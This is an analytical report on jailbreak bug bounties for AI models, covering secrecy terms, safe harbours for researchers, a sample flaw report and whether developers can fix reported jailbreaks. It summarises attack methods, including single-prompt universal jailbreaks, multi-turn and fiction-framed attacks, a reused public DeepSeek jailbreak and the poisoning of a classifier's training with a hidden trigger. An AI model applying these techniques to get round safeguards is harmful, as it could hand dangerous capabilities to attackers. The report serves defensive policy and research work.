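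A bounty that finds no universal jailbreak is harder to interpret, because researchers outside it may still find a narrower one. *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model* (Miller, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that more than 1,000 hours of outside bounty testing before Fable 5's launch had found no universal jailbreak. That may be correct, since Anthropic did not consider the Amazon researchers' jailbreak universal, but the bounty result was no basis for predicting that this jailbreak would take the model off the market within days of the launch.

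Anthropic does not appear to have published what it paid in the later rounds. OpenAI does not appear to have published any results from its biological bounties, such as how many people took part or whether anyone won. It doubled the reward for GPT-5.5 with 18 days of testing left, which may mean nobody had claimed it yet.

### What counts as a win

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set four conditions. The participant had to use a single prompt, start from a clean chat (presumably a new conversation with nothing in it to prepare the model), get all five questions answered, and avoid triggering moderation. The prompt also had to work in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's programming app. A literal reading of the rules gives these results:

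| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| One prompt gets all five answers and triggers nothing | Wins the top reward, if nobody has already won it |
| One prompt gets four of the five answers | Smaller award at OpenAI's discretion |
| Five prompts get one answer each | Smaller award at OpenAI's discretion |
| A series of messages gradually leads the model to all five answers | Does not meet the one-prompt condition |
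| One prompt gets all five answers but triggers moderation | Does not meet the moderation condition |
| One prompt gets all five answers in ChatGPT but not in Codex Desktop | Out of scope |
| One prompt unlocks every kind of hacking help | Out of scope |

Requiring an answer to every question makes the test much stricter than it may look. If a jailbreak works on each question 80% of the time, and the questions are independent, it has a 33% chance of getting answers to all five. Under the 2025 rules, which had ten questions, the chance would have been 11%. A real attacker could ask a failed question again.

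The one-prompt rule makes submissions easy to check, since OpenAI's staff can paste the prompt into a new chat. It also targets jailbreaks that would be especially dangerous if leaked, because anyone could copy them. VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* makes a similar point about attackers reusing a jailbreak across sessions and users. But someone could share a file of five prompts almost as easily as a file of one. OpenAI's 2025 rules allowed for this by offering $10,000 to a team that used several prompts.

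The rule also excludes attacks that take several messages. Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers got information related to biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns. That information might not be detailed enough to qualify for the bounty, but someone planning a weapon over several months would have no reason to stop after one message.

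The moderation condition is easier to defend, because moderation is one of the safeguards under test and may lead OpenAI to close the account. But a user who receives the answer before anyone acts still has it.

Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak more loosely than OpenAI does. Sharma and colleagues count any general approach to prompting, including an automated one, so a participant can adapt the wording to each question. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, participants who had passed seven of the eight levels needed at least three more hours of work to pass the last. They might have won nothing under OpenAI's rules, even though they had found a way to get every answer.

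Neither company's biological bounty pays for universal jailbreaks in other domains. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's bounty covered that model family but not cyberattacks.

### Secrecy

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support paying for jailbreaks but object to the terms. Anthropic's continuing programme requires participants to keep the jailbreaks, the questions and details of the classifiers secret. They may disclose little beyond the programme's existence and their participation in it, while Anthropic can use or publish their submissions indefinitely. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. It is unclear whether either agreement lets participants warn other vendors.

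These terms are unusual even by the companies' own standards. In its general bounty for security flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish what they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially without guaranteed payment. They also cite users of the forum Hacker News who objected to the terms of the GPT-5.5 bounty, including one who wrote that the work was in their field but that an NDA was "a lot to ask".

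The argument for confidentiality is that publishing a biological jailbreak is more dangerous than publishing most security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree with much of this. They say a powerful jailbreak is not safe to post openly before it is fixed, and they would let an NDA permanently cover full prompts and harmful answers. But they want participants to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and to tell governments about it at any time.

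Their proposal seems to keep nearly all the benefits of secrecy. A tester who announced that they had broken a model in March, and that the vendor took six weeks to fix it, would give an attacker very little help. A general description of the method is riskier, since it might suggest variations that still work. But Cunningham and colleagues published general descriptions of two kinds of attack on Anthropic's older classifiers, so the company evidently thinks some descriptions are safe. Under the NDA, Anthropic decides which ones the public sees.

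Vetting is easier to justify than permanent secrecy. The companies let participants do things that could get an ordinary user banned, and show them a list of questions that reveals what the safeguards are meant to stop. Anthropic chose its 2024 participants for their experience, available time and ethical judgement, and accepted newcomers as well as professionals. But vetting can exclude skilled people with unexpected backgrounds. The best performer on Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer, who might not have looked promising on an application that asked for biosecurity experience.

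People who fail the vetting or refuse the NDA have fewer ways to report a jailbreak, but they can still report one to Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far, in Anthropic's case, when they write that such people have nowhere safe to disclose a CBRN jailbreak directly to a developer. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* has a form for universal jailbreaks that produce information about biological threats, and the page mentions neither an NDA nor a reward. The form does not cover narrow jailbreaks, or chemical and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also accepts jailbreaks by email, but does not promise payment.

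### Who grades the reports

Both companies judge the attacks on their own models. Anthropic decides what to pay using an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion", and OpenAI gives partial awards at its discretion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate what testers find, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attack.

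A company has two good reasons to keep part of a rubric secret. Publishing the rubric for a question about weapons would reveal an outline of the answer. Testers can also tailor their submissions to the rubric, as many did in 2024. Neither reason applies to the rest of the marking scheme. Sharma and colleagues published the pass mark for the 2024 round without revealing any answers. A company could also publish how many questions a jailbreak must answer and what it pays for each result.

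Barton-Cooper and Gleave want enough detail for an expert in the field to tell whether a report qualifies. They would also let a participant appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule that expert only with approval from its leadership, and it would have to count the decision in published statistics.

There is no public evidence that either company has cheated a participant, and Anthropic has published successful attacks on its own classifiers. But the NDA would make unfair grading hard to detect. A participant who thinks their report deserved $35,000 cannot show it to another expert without Anthropic's consent. Hacker News users complained that OpenAI's participants have no recourse if OpenAI rejects their work. Independent grading would make the NDA much easier to accept, even if every jailbreak stayed secret.

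Critics have also objected to short testing windows, such as the one for GPT-5.5, which ran from April 28 to July 27, 2026. This objection is much weaker now that both companies accept applications all year, but each still concentrates on its newest models. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from the bounty when the window closed, so a universal jailbreak that worked only on that model would no longer qualify, even if many people still used the model.

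### Anthropic's open programme for hacking jailbreaks

By contrast, Anthropic's open channel for jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities requires no NDA. Participants can publish a jailbreak after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and are free to report it to other vendors. Anthropic announced the channel on June 30, 2026, the day the US government lifted its export controls on the model, and opened it on HackerOne in July.

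The programme also accepts narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreak severity in which breadth is only one of four factors, so a technique that unlocked a single, very dangerous ability could still get a high rating. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company promised to set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and to begin work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them.

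Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the contrast with the biological bounty better than the severity of the risk does. Anthropic had just lost nearly three weeks of sales of its newest model over a hacking jailbreak, and needed to show the government that it could handle the next one. The timing fits, but the subjects also differ. Security researchers are used to publishing flaws, which helps defenders repair their software, whereas the human body can't be patched against a new pathogen in the same way.

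That difference justifies stricter rules for biological answers, but it only partly explains the secrecy around the jailbreaks themselves. A published hacking jailbreak could also give attackers a dangerous ability until Anthropic blocked it, and Anthropic manages that risk by agreeing a publication date with the finder. It could do the same for a general account of a biological jailbreak it has already fixed, with the prompts and answers removed.

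It is too early to tell how well the open programme works. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many reports it has received or acted on. It has said it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, a later version of the model, but has not said whether the programme helped to establish this.

The programme's main weakness may be that it pays nothing. Someone who finds a hacking jailbreak for Fable 5 can give it to Anthropic for free or try to sell it to criminals. Anthropic justifies its biological bounty partly by arguing that a legitimate buyer should compete with the black market. That argument applies at least as well to hacking jailbreaks, which already have paying customers, as the Kriminal.ai service showed.

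## The case for open reporting channels and legal protection for researchers

Finding a jailbreak usually means breaking the developer's terms of service, which forbid users to seek harmful answers. A researcher testing a safeguard types much the same things as a criminal trying to defeat it. Supporters of open reporting want every developer to accept jailbreak reports from anyone, all year, under published rules. They also want a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue, report or ban people who test in good faith and follow those rules. Some also want developers to pay for reports, but a developer can offer a reporting channel and a safe harbour without paying.

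### What researchers risk

The best-documented risk is losing an account. Drawing on their own experience of testing models, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported cases in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often. It repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, an artist who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarised existing images. Suspensions could cost a user hundreds of dollars in fees, and opening a new account was hard because the bans also covered credit cards and email addresses. An academic who loses an account may also have to stop unrelated work on the same model.

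Lawsuits are possible, but there is less evidence of them. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds the access they have, but it is unclear whether typing a jailbreak into one's own account does either. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who get around technical locks on copyrighted material, and security researchers found it so restrictive that they asked for an exemption. Longpre and colleagues' AI example is OpenAI's response to a copyright suit by the New York Times, in which the company alleged that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI made the allegation in its own defence, not in a suit against a researcher, but it could still worry a cautious researcher.

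In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it covers only people looking for "a security flaw or vulnerability". Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Most vendors maintain that a jailbreak is only a policy violation, not a security vulnerability, and so don't pay bounties for it. If they are right, the department's policy may not protect the person who finds one.

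Companies' own safe harbours can have the same gap. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from the policy's scope but asks people to report jailbreaks by email. It promises not to take legal action against those who research and disclose vulnerabilities in accordance with the policy. Because the testing that produces a jailbreak is out of scope, it is unclear whether this promise covers someone who reports one as asked. Anthropic also decides, in its "sole determination", whether a researcher acted in good faith.

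Longpre and colleagues informally asked people in the field how these risks affected their work. Some researchers chose less sensitive topics, such as harmful text instead of harmful images, or shared their results only with close contacts. Many waited to see what happened to others first. This was not a systematic survey, and it left out people who had avoided the work altogether, so it could understate the effect as easily as overstate it.

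### What the proposals ask for

Longpre and colleagues proposed two safe harbours, one to protect researchers legally and one to protect their accounts. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue under the two US laws and would waive its terms of service for research that follows its disclosure rules. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

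Under the second, a "technical" safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would also let them appeal suspensions and reinstate anyone it had penalised wrongly. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or touching their data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Both protections would cover research into any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks. For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith.

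A company can waive its right to sue researchers, but it cannot prevent prosecutors from charging them. Generating some kinds of content, especially certain images, can be a crime whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, protect this testing by law. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre complained in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress encouraged protection for security research but not yet for research on AI safety.

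*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), another paper that Longpre led, called for a standard flaw report, which would give every vendor the same information in the same form. It also called for rules of engagement that set out in advance what testers may do without losing their protection.

In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute considered, in the institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, how far existing practice for software flaws could help with jailbreaks, which they call "safeguard bypasses". According to Professional Security, they gave advice for both bounty and disclosure programmes, drawing partly on the institute's experience of judging Gray Swan's contest for attacks on AI agents.

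Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the two agencies' advice. A programme needs a clearly defined scope, so that participants know what counts as success. The developer should look for weaknesses and address them before inviting outsiders. Each report should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through a unique number. The agencies broadly welcomed such programmes but warned that having one does not automatically make a model safer. They left open how public a programme should be, and did not ask every developer to accept reports from everyone.

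In January, HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which turns the legal part of these ideas into standard terms that a company can adopt. A company that adopts them commits to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party sues them. In its guidance, HackerOne agrees with Longpre and colleagues that a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith, and adds that a company cannot withdraw the protection after the research is done.

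The terms apply only to systems that the company owns or controls. They do not change the scope of its programme, so a company could presumably promise not to sue people for jailbreaking its model but still refuse to reward their reports. Each company also has to opt in to the AI safe harbour, whereas HackerOne turns on its older one for security research by default in new programmes.

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked developers to take four measures immediately:

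- Narrow the NDAs in their bounties, including by letting participants warn other vendors.
- Publish the rubric they use to decide which jailbreaks are severe.
- Keep reporting channels open all year and cover many kinds of harm, including both CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.
- Share data on jailbreaks, and the best ways to block them, regularly with other vendors.

The last measure resembles how makers of self-driving cars share crash data. It would use an existing agreement between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the public to know how much the members use the agreement.

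None of the four measures is a legal safe harbour, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that researchers may not feel safe without one. A developer could adopt all four and still ban the account of the person who sent the report. HackerOne's terms do protect the researcher, but they do not oblige anyone to act on the report. The full case for open reporting requires both legal protection for researchers and a commitment to act on what they report.

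### A sample flaw report

Suppose a customer finds a universal jailbreak for the supermarket's recipe assistant. The first nine fields below are adapted from Anthropic's disclosure policy, and the last is an addition.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | One fixed paragraph gets the assistant to answer any question about desserts |
| Type and severity | Universal jailbreak, low severity in the reporter's opinion |
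| Location | Recipe assistant on the supermarket's website, version 3.2, tested on May 4 |
| Steps to reproduce | Start a new chat, paste in the attached paragraph, then ask for any dessert |
| Technical details | Worked in 27 of 30 attempts, three for each of ten desserts. Without the paragraph, the assistant refused all 30 times |
| Proof | The paragraph and one full conversation, in a restricted attachment |
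| Possible impact | Customers can get forbidden recipes. No effect on other customers' data or baskets |
| Suggested fix | Check the assistant's answers for dessert recipes, as well as customers' questions |
| Plans to publish | A general description on August 2, 90 days after the report |
| Other vendors | Also works on a rival supermarket's assistant. The rival has received a separate report |

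Anthropic wrote its list for ordinary security flaws, so some fields need adapting for jailbreaks. The location of a software flaw is often a web address, but the location of a jailbreak has to include the model version, because a technique that works on one version may fail on the next.

The technical details in a jailbreak report need more care than those for most software flaws. A model's answers vary, so one successful conversation proves little, but 27 successes in 30 attempts show that the jailbreak is reliable. The attempts without the jailbreak paragraph matter just as much, because they show whether the assistant would have given out the pavlova recipe anyway.

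If the paragraph is in a restricted attachment, staff can share the rest of the report without spreading the jailbreak. If the subject is dangerous, the reporter should also redact the answers, as Barton-Cooper did when writing to xAI. The supermarket's staff can disagree about the severity and ignore the suggested fix, since an outsider can't see how the assistant works. But they have enough information to repeat the test the same day, and they know when the public will hear about the jailbreak.

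The last field follows Anthropic's advice to send a separate report to each company a flaw affects. This is practical for two supermarkets but laborious when one jailbreak works on a dozen models.

### Which developers have adopted any of this

OpenAI made the clearest early change when it extended its safe harbour to research on the safety of its models, after seeing a draft of the paper by Longpre and colleagues. By July 2024, its bounty rules extended that protection to jailbreak research but offered no reward for it. A developer can therefore protect people who study jailbreaks without paying them.

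Anthropic has opened more channels, including an email address, a form for jailbreaks involving biology and a programme for those involving hacking, but it makes a weaker legal promise. Its general bounty policy, published in May 2026, still puts jailbreaks out of scope and lets the company judge whether a researcher acted in good faith. In HackerOne's record of that policy, the field for the new AI safe harbour is empty. This doesn't prove that Anthropic rejected those terms, but the policy contains nothing equivalent.

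Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Meta with bug bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors". Both accounts could be right if Meta pays for reports of other flaws that might contribute to a catastrophe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite the index's risk assessment grades, none of which was higher than a C+. Only one of the six indicators behind those grades concerns bug bounties, so the grades are weak evidence of how a company treats jailbreak reports.

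Some of the four measures are partly in place. The biological bounties now run all year, and Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that enable hacking. But the bounties' NDAs are still strict, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want other developers to open channels like the one for Fable 5.

Smaller companies are further behind. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a version of the study of 264 companies described earlier, found that 36% had no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw. Of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, 67% included some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that did not. The difference probably reflects how thorough the companies are in general, because policies that mentioned AI were also more complete in every other respect. A safe harbour also doesn't guarantee protection for jailbreak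 research, since most of the policies that mentioned jailbreaks excluded them.

Researchers can also report jailbreaks to a third party such as 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, which accepts them for many companies' models, including Fable 5. But Mozilla cannot waive Anthropic's terms of service, so a researcher who earns a reward from 0DIN could still lose the account they used to earn it.

### Malicious testers who claim good faith

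A criminal could claim to be a researcher. The CyberUp Campaign's *The question of defining good faith security research* describes four principles that emerged from UK respondents' suggestions for recognising good-faith research. One is that the person intends to improve security. Intent is hard to judge from a chat log, because a request for help with a poison looks the same whether the user plans to report the answer or use it.

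Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour should depend on what the person did, as judged afterwards. Suppose a fraudster finds a jailbreak, uses it for a week to write fraudulent emails, and reports it only after noticing that the company is investigating. The safe harbour would not apply, because the fraudster broke its rules by causing harm and delaying the report. Someone who never reports anything gets no protection either. A legal safe harbour therefore gives criminals very little, and the threat of a lawsuit over terms of service was probably not deterring people already willing to commit fraud.

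Protecting researchers' accounts is riskier, because a company that stopped monitoring and banning anyone who claimed to be a researcher would lose those safeguards against any attacker who made the same claim.

Longpre and colleagues propose two solutions to this. One is for universities or nonprofits to approve researchers in advance, as the University of Michigan has done for access to Meta's social media data. Each organisation would have its own access keys and answer for any misuse of them. The other is a quick, transparent appeal after a suspension.

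Advance approval works well for academics but could exclude people without an institution, such as the lawyer who did best on Gray Swan's Arena. A company could also approve only friendly partners. If suspended users can appeal instead, anyone can take part, and attackers stay locked out while the company checks. Honest researchers also lose access for a while, which seems acceptable for the most dangerous subjects if the company answers appeals within days rather than months. So a developer can reasonably offer legal protection to everyone while exempting only approved researchers from suspension.

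### The burden of reading reports

The NCSC and the AI Security Institute warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work. Meta's general bug bounty, for example, received nearly 10,000 reports in 2024. If a first look at each report took half an hour, the total would be about 5,000 hours a year, or the work of about three full-time staff, which a company of Meta's size can easily afford but a start-up with 20 employees cannot.

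Published rules can reduce the work of reviewing reports. Anthropic's general bounty requires a working demonstration of each flaw, and the company may close wrong or purely theoretical reports produced by an automated scanner or an AI model. A similar rule would suit jailbreaks, which are often easier to check than software flaws. If a report includes the exact prompt, a program can run it 20 times and have a model grade the answers before anyone reads the report. The grader will make mistakes, so staff should still check a sample of the rejected reports, especially on dangerous subjects.

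The two UK agencies said that developers need good basic security practices before they open a programme. According to Professional Security, they were concerned that reports might otherwise not be handled properly. A reporting address that nobody reads could even do harm, because the reporter may stay silent in the belief that someone is fixing the problem. The demand that every developer open a channel immediately is therefore too strong for the smallest companies, but reasonable for companies with the most capable models, since they already employ teams to study misuse.

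### Liability for known flaws

The objection that companies are least likely to make in public is that reports could be used against them in lawsuits. If someone reports a jailbreak and the company does not fix it before an attacker uses it to hurt people, the victims' lawyers can use the report to show that the company knew. Without the report, the company could say that it had no warning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect, without direct evidence, that fear of such lawsuits is one reason vendors leave reports unanswered.

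Developers worry about liability in general. OpenAI once supported SB 3444, a liability bill covering mass harm caused with frontier AI, but withdrew its support after public criticism. Anthropic lobbied against the bill. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies, including OpenAI and Google. Most of these suits are about chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, not about jailbreaks, but they help explain why a company's lawyers might prefer to have fewer warnings on file.

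Refusing reports would do little to protect a developer from lawsuits. The reporter keeps a copy of the email and can publish it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave did publish the story of the report to xAI. A court might well think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that investigated it. Developers also create similar records every time they red-team a model, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so one more report adds little to what a plaintiff could already find.

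Under some privacy laws, a company may have to report a data breach when an outsider gets into its systems. HackerOne suggests that a clear statement authorising good-faith testing may help the company show that no breach occurred. This is useful for ordinary security flaws but does little for jailbreaks, which rarely expose anyone's data.

The objection is more serious for jailbreaks that a company knows about but cannot fix quickly, because there will be a record that the company knew about them for months without fixing them. Software vendors face the same problem with slow patches and still accept reports. A law could help by treating a quick response to a report as evidence of reasonable care, so that a company would be safer reading its reports than ignoring them.

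### Evidence from open programmes

For ordinary software, the evidence supports open reporting. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research showing that bug bounties increase the number of flaws that outsiders report, often at a lower cost than finding them in-house. Independent researchers have also found important weaknesses in AI models without an invitation. By early 2024, they had shown that safeguards could fail in less widely spoken languages, and that customers could remove them by training the models further through developers' own services. Those models are now old, but the Amazon researchers' work on Fable 5 in 2026 shows that outsiders still find things that thousands of hours of pre-release testing missed.

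Anthropic's tests of its classifiers allow a rough comparison between a closed programme and an open one. Nobody in the private bounty of 2024 got the model to answer every question in enough detail, whereas four participants passed every level of the public challenge in 2025. The difference cannot be credited to openness alone, because the private bounty tested a much stricter prototype with different questions. The public challenge shows that a company can let strangers attack a model and publish the results without any reported harm, but it lasted only a week, and Anthropic chose questions about a single subject.

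There is less evidence about permanent channels. Google's AI bounty received a manageable number of reports in its first year, but it excluded jailbreaks, and Brown and Jaycox expected significant growth. A channel that accepted jailbreaks would probably receive many more reports.

The best test of open reporting is Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking, because anyone can take part and criminals want the capability involved. Anthropic would help settle much of this argument if it published how many reports it received, how many were valid and how long each fix took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to have figures like these for every model.

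## Whether a reported jailbreak can be fixed

A developer gains little by paying for a report of a jailbreak that nobody can fix, and publishing the jailbreak after 90 days only spreads a technique that still works. Brown and Jaycox doubted that Google could ever stop every jailbreak, and this doubt is one reason vendors exclude jailbreaks from bounties. Supporters of open reporting think developers could fix most of the jailbreaks reported to them.

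FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave runs, has published both views. In 2025 it wrote in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that there were "still no technical solutions to many of the problems we find". When it launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026, it said that "all of this is fixable". The first statement covered more than jailbreaks, defences improved between the two, and "fixed" can mean several different things.

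### Four meanings of "fixed"

Suppose a customer reports that the supermarket's recipe assistant gives out dessert recipes if someone asks for them as part of a bedtime story. The supermarket could fix this in four ways, each more ambitious than the last:

- It blocks the exact prompt. The reported paragraph stops working, but a customer who changes a few words still gets the recipe.
- It blocks the technique. No bedtime story produces a dessert recipe, whatever the wording or the dessert.
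- It blocks the class of techniques. Plays, songs and film scripts fail too, because the assistant recognises a request for a dessert inside any kind of fiction.
- It makes the assistant robust. Techniques that nobody has reported or even thought of also fail.

Blocking the exact prompt is easy but achieves almost nothing. Nobody has made a model fully robust, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. It is more useful to ask how often developers can block a technique or a whole class of jailbreaks.

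Developers don't always manage to fix the whole class of jailbreaks that a reported prompt belongs to. *Malicious Use of Generative AI*, from the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of a well-known role-playing prompt. Developers have programmed their systems to stop it, but other role-playing methods can still work, especially when combined with other techniques.

A vendor that retests only the reported prompt cannot tell whether its fix also works against other attacks. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) uses a harder test. It removes every example of one type of jailbreak from the training data, trains a classifier on the rest, and checks whether the classifier recognises the missing type. It does this for five types in turn. A classifier that passes has learned something that applies beyond the attacks in its training data.

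### The tools and what they cost

The quickest defence is a filter that recognises the reported text. A programmer can write one in a day, and it inconveniences almost no one, since few honest customers would type the same paragraph. Developers seem to use such filters. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work badly because vendors patch the widely shared ones. They wrote new versions based on the same ideas, and many of these worked.

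Updating a classifier takes time, but it can block a jailbreak technique or a whole class of them without changing the model. Anthropic updated Fable 5's classifiers within weeks of the Amazon researchers' report. A classifier that looks for a broad pattern will also block harmless requests that fit it. OpenAI limits this problem in GPT-5.6 Sol with a two-step check. One classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If the activity looks suspicious, the answer pauses while a second system checks whether it should continue. The first classifier can then be oversensitive without blocking many users' answers. On a deliberately difficult test, OpenAI's monitoring caught 94.8% of high-risk activity in biology but only 80.6% in cybersecurity.

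Retraining changes the model's own tendency to refuse. It can be fairly quick before a release, as when OpenAI supplied an updated GPT-6.2 Astra a week after SecureBio reported a problem. But retraining may improve one behaviour and worsen another. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless requests, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5, but gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most serious requests, up from 4.2%. The tests ran the model without its classifiers and used harder prompts than ordinary traffic contains, so the rates are weak evidence of what a typical user would see.

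OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that tries a prompt and revises it based on the reply. This retraining has helped against some attacks more than others. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails about a sixth as often as an earlier model on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, in which a user tries to override the product's standing instructions. Such an attack is closer to a jailbreak than to instructions hidden in a web page. However, on OpenAI's test of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, Sol without its other safeguards did about as well as GPT-5.5.

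Monitoring and account action can stop a person from using a jailbreak, though they don't fix it. OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger its systems, and may restrict or ban them. This works even against a technique nobody knows how to block, and it most hinders attackers whose projects need many answers. But an attacker can open another account, and a security researcher who looks like an attacker may lose theirs. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" for this reason.

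### Learning from a few reports

A single report would be far more valuable if it helped a developer block attacks that nobody had reported yet. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) proposes a way to do this. The developer takes one or a few examples of a new jailbreak, has a language model write many variations, and trains a classifier on them. With one example of each type of jailbreak, the best classifier cut the success rate of attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and that of related but unseen attacks by a factor of more than 15. The models and attacks are now old, but the results suggest that a developer can use one report to block a technique and much of its class, with weaker protection against attacks less similar to the original example.

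Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) write in *Rapid Poison* that this method is now in production, including in Anthropic's stricter safeguards against CBRN weapons. They also found that someone who gets malicious text into the training process can train the classifier to block harmless requests with a chosen feature, or to ignore jailbreaks that carry a chosen signal. The second attack worked even for types of jailbreak that the defender had trained the classifier to catch.

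This isn't evidence that anyone has done it to a real product, but it matters for open reporting, because a channel that fed strangers' reports straight into training would give attackers an obvious way to influence that training. Staff should check the reports first, although this slows the rapid response slightly.

OpenAI has published a more recent example of a fix. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips searching for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack's success rate was 10.0%, which fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened them.

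The fix clearly worked against that attack, but the published result does not show how well it would work against a modified version. The 83.0% is also worrying because it means GPT-5.6 Sol kept almost all of its ability under this jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues had found that jailbreaks made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science questions, which offered some accidental protection.

### What happened when testers came back

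The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds before its launch in July 2026, and OpenAI improved the safeguards each time AISI reported jailbreaks. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI had therefore blocked some prompts, and perhaps some techniques, but not the whole class of jailbreaks.

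Unlike ordinary attackers, AISI could read the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and the monitoring system's reasoning, and could see immediately whether a classifier had flagged an attempt. Its results show that skilled people with this information could break the system in hours, but not how long a criminal with an ordinary account would need.

An earlier case shows why retesting matters. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI could not confirm whether the updates worked because a configuration problem prevented it from checking the final version.

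### An old jailbreak that still worked

Some developers have not blocked even the exact prompt that was published. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose files anyone can download. The model refused every direct request from the FAR.AI team for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. The team then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

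Struppek and colleagues correctly point out that a developer cannot patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded. But that doesn't explain this result, because they attacked the model through DeepSeek's own online service, and DeepSeek could have put a filter or a classifier in front of it. We cannot tell from the test whether DeepSeek knew about the jailbreak, but a developer that watched public forums could have found it.

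When people run their own copies of an open model, the developer can fix a reported jailbreak only in the next version, and users can keep the old one. A bounty for jailbreaks of an open model therefore makes most sense before release.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard gives the best evidence on whether developers can block classes of attack, because it put four companies' models through the same tests. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. Each attack combined several of them, and more than 100 million combinations were valid. The team tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by one experienced red teamer.

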